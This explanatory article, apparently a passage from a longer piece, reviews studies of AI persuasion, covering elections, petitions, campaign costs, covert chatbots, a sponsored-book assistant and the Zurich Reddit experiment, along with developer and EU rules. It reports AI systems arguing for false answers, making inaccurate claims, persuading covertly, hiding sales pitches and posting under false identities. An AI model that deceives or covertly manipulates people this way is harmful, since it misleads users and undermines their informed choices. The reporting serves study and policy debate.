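An AI can become less persuasive as people have more exchanges with it. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent, after they had stayed confident in a right answer that it argued against. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A static message gives people fewer chances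 to notice that the writer is wrong.

The speed of the exchange might also matter. Long, instant replies may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, a possibility acknowledged in the debater study. Opinions adopted without much scrutiny should fade faster, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of facts together.

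### Do the facts have to be true?

The settings that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

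False claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of making more factual claims. To test this, the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model told simply to use facts, and if anything slightly less. This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But two other results also favour the by-product explanation. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training models on earlier persuasive conversations also made them almost 5 percentage points more accurate without detectably changing how persuasive they were.

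False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the debater study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' belief that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Deception still worked in the quiz, even though people were better able to check an argument against their own knowledge. Quiz takers on their own answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly. Claude raised this to 82.4 percent when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1 percent when it argued for wrong ones.

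*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, but that it became much worse at this when told to use only accurate information. An accuracy requirement probably limits an AI most when little true evidence supports the position it is arguing.

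## Do the laboratory effects carry over to persuasion at scale?

Conversations with AI have changed voting intentions and led people to sign real petitions, but almost all of this evidence comes from paid participants. Few people stay to talk when a campaign's chatbot contacts them. In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point. People seem easier to influence when they have asked an AI for advice, as shoppers do.

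### The case for concern

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people explained which candidate they preferred and why, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chats took about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

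The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, which voted in 2025. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, and that roughly one in ten participants changed how they said they would vote. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

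Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because a point on a preference scale is not a percentage point of votes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI chats with campaign ads directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points after a chat with one of four AI models, and by 13.5 points after a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chats contained a median of 614 words from the AI, far more than anyone can say in a minute, so the gap doesn't measure the interactivity premium.

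A change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign a petition, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, the treatment group was 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic, and in the second it was 19.7 points more likely. The treatment group also gave slightly more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

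The AI set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Instructing the AI to concentrate on information was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined several techniques. The researchers found no correlation between the two outcomes, but they had only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest one. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

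The 41 to 52 percent advantage of conversation over static messages in changing opinions may therefore not carry over to signatures or votes. The petition experiments didn't test a static message, so they can't show how many signatures one would have collected.

### What does it cost to reach people?

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure the second step, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message. A campaign also has to pay for the first:

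Cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / effect per person

In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure to estimate what each method would cost a campaign:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
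|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, recruited through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, recruited the same way with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

These estimates favour chatbots mainly because the researchers assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its survey effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of it. The 1 percent was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would also cost more if their effect shrank outside the survey. Judging by the transcripts, it probably would, because people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than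 the survey participants. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper tool.

Chatbots are also harder to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, again assuming the full survey effect.

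Even a large premium may therefore matter little. If S is again the effect of the static message and C the effect of the conversation, the conversation has the larger total effect only when the number of people who talk exceeds S/C times the number who read. With the premiums that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in Britain, S/C is between 0.66 and 0.71, so a campaign would need about two conversations for every three readers. The 73 conversations from the Meta advertisement would have the same total effect as 103 to 111 people reading a static message. That is about 1.3 percent of those who saw the advertisement, and a short text could plausibly get that many readers. If the premium fades within a month, as it largely did in the first British study, the campaign would need almost as many conversations as readers.

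Static text is also cheaper to repeat. Once an AI has written a message, a campaign can show it to a million people without generating it again, but every conversation needs new computing. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation for computing, the same as their higher estimate of the cost of showing one person a YouTube advertisement.

Conversational AI looks more economical as a replacement for human canvassers, who also have to find people willing to talk. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections that texted voters using AI systems capable of thousands of conversations a day.

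### What happens when the AI is already in use?

A persuader who controlled a chatbot that people already used would not need to recruit anyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

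Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

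The experiment doesn't show whether the covert chatbot had so little effect because it had to hide its aim or because it had few chances to argue. The chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and then argue without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A chatbot that raised the policy itself might have had a larger effect, but users might also have noticed what it was doing. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and people may discuss other subjects with a chatbot much more often.

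Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a setting where the opportunity to persuade people already existed. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI shopping assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book |
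|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Replacing the search engine with a chat made no significant difference unless the researchers told the assistant to sell. The increase therefore came from active persuasion, and the chat format had little effect by itself. A search page with equally persuasive written descriptions might have produced some of the same increase, but the experiment didn't include one.

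Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but even the concealed version was much more effective than search. Fewer than 15 percent of the people who used the concealed version reported any bias. The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion.

The participants had asked the assistant for a recommendation and probably had no strong feelings about most of the books. People using a chatbot for other tasks haven't asked it to change their view of an economic policy, and they may already have reasons for that view. These differences could explain why selling worked so much better than covert political argument. The stakes were also low, since only 30 to 39 percent of participants kept their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead. This share did not differ significantly between the groups.

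### Why are some researchers sceptical?

Political scientists had found small campaign effects long before chatbots. In a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact had an average persuasive effect of about zero in US general elections. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Voters in a real campaign can ignore a message, and they also hear from the other side.

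Misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a similar argument about AI in a 2023 essay. They wrote that AI would not greatly increase the influence of misinformation, because demand limits how much of it people consume more than supply does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments, but argues that getting their attention in the first place is much harder. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of the election study by Lin and colleagues, also says that getting people to engage is difficult.

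The 2026 midterms provided some evidence for this view. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to its AI texts. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of every million voters targeted, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged for at least an hour. The chats in the experiments were much shorter than an hour, so the number of conversations long enough to persuade someone is probably between the number of hour-long conversations and the number of replies.

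Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is weaker because many things can move an election and the advertisements were not conversations. An effect of a few tenths of a point would also be too small to detect in the results, but it could still decide a close race.

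The main reply to the sceptics is that the exposure barrier is disappearing as people turn to chatbots for political information. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of such information. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of a widely used system could exploit this reliance for mass persuasion.

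But growing chatbot use removes only part of the barrier. Participants in the eight-week experiment already used the chatbot, yet its covert arguments had little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models changed opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The risk is probably greatest when people ask for a recommendation, such as whom to vote for, and someone has instructed the AI to favour one answer. None of these studies tested that situation with voters.

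### The Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt to measure AI persuasion outside a paid study caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did not disclose the use of AI, and some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used another model to estimate the reader's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts.

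In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, measured by the awards users give to persuasive replies. The forum's moderators and Reddit condemned the experiment when it became public in April 2025. Users had not agreed to take part, the AI comments had given false identities, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers decided not to publish the results.

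The experiment is also weak evidence about conversation. The AI mostly wrote single comments replying to a view someone had posted, so they were closer to tailored static messages than to conversations. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI comments, and everyone who posted a view had asked for counterarguments.

### How do developers and regulators treat the risk?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. OpenAI rated its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticised the rating in their 2025 paper because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which is a poor guide to how much the messages change opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and said it would address the problem through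 other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to cause severe harm at scale by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with the model.

Developers can also train models to refuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. But in the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, which involved ordinary political persuasion, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI carried out the assigned task in every conversation.

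Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The last condition, significant harm, excludes many cases. A shopping assistant that hides its sales pitch is deceptive, but buying an unwanted e-book would hardly count as significant harm. An AI that openly persuades voters with accurate arguments would not meet the first condition. Article 5 does not distinguish between conversation and static text.

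The Act's transparency rules, which it scheduled for August 2026, do treat the formats differently. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. But disclosure may do little to reduce persuasion. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

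The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about conversation. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and highlights multi-turn interactions and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It doesn't set separate limits for conversations and static messages.
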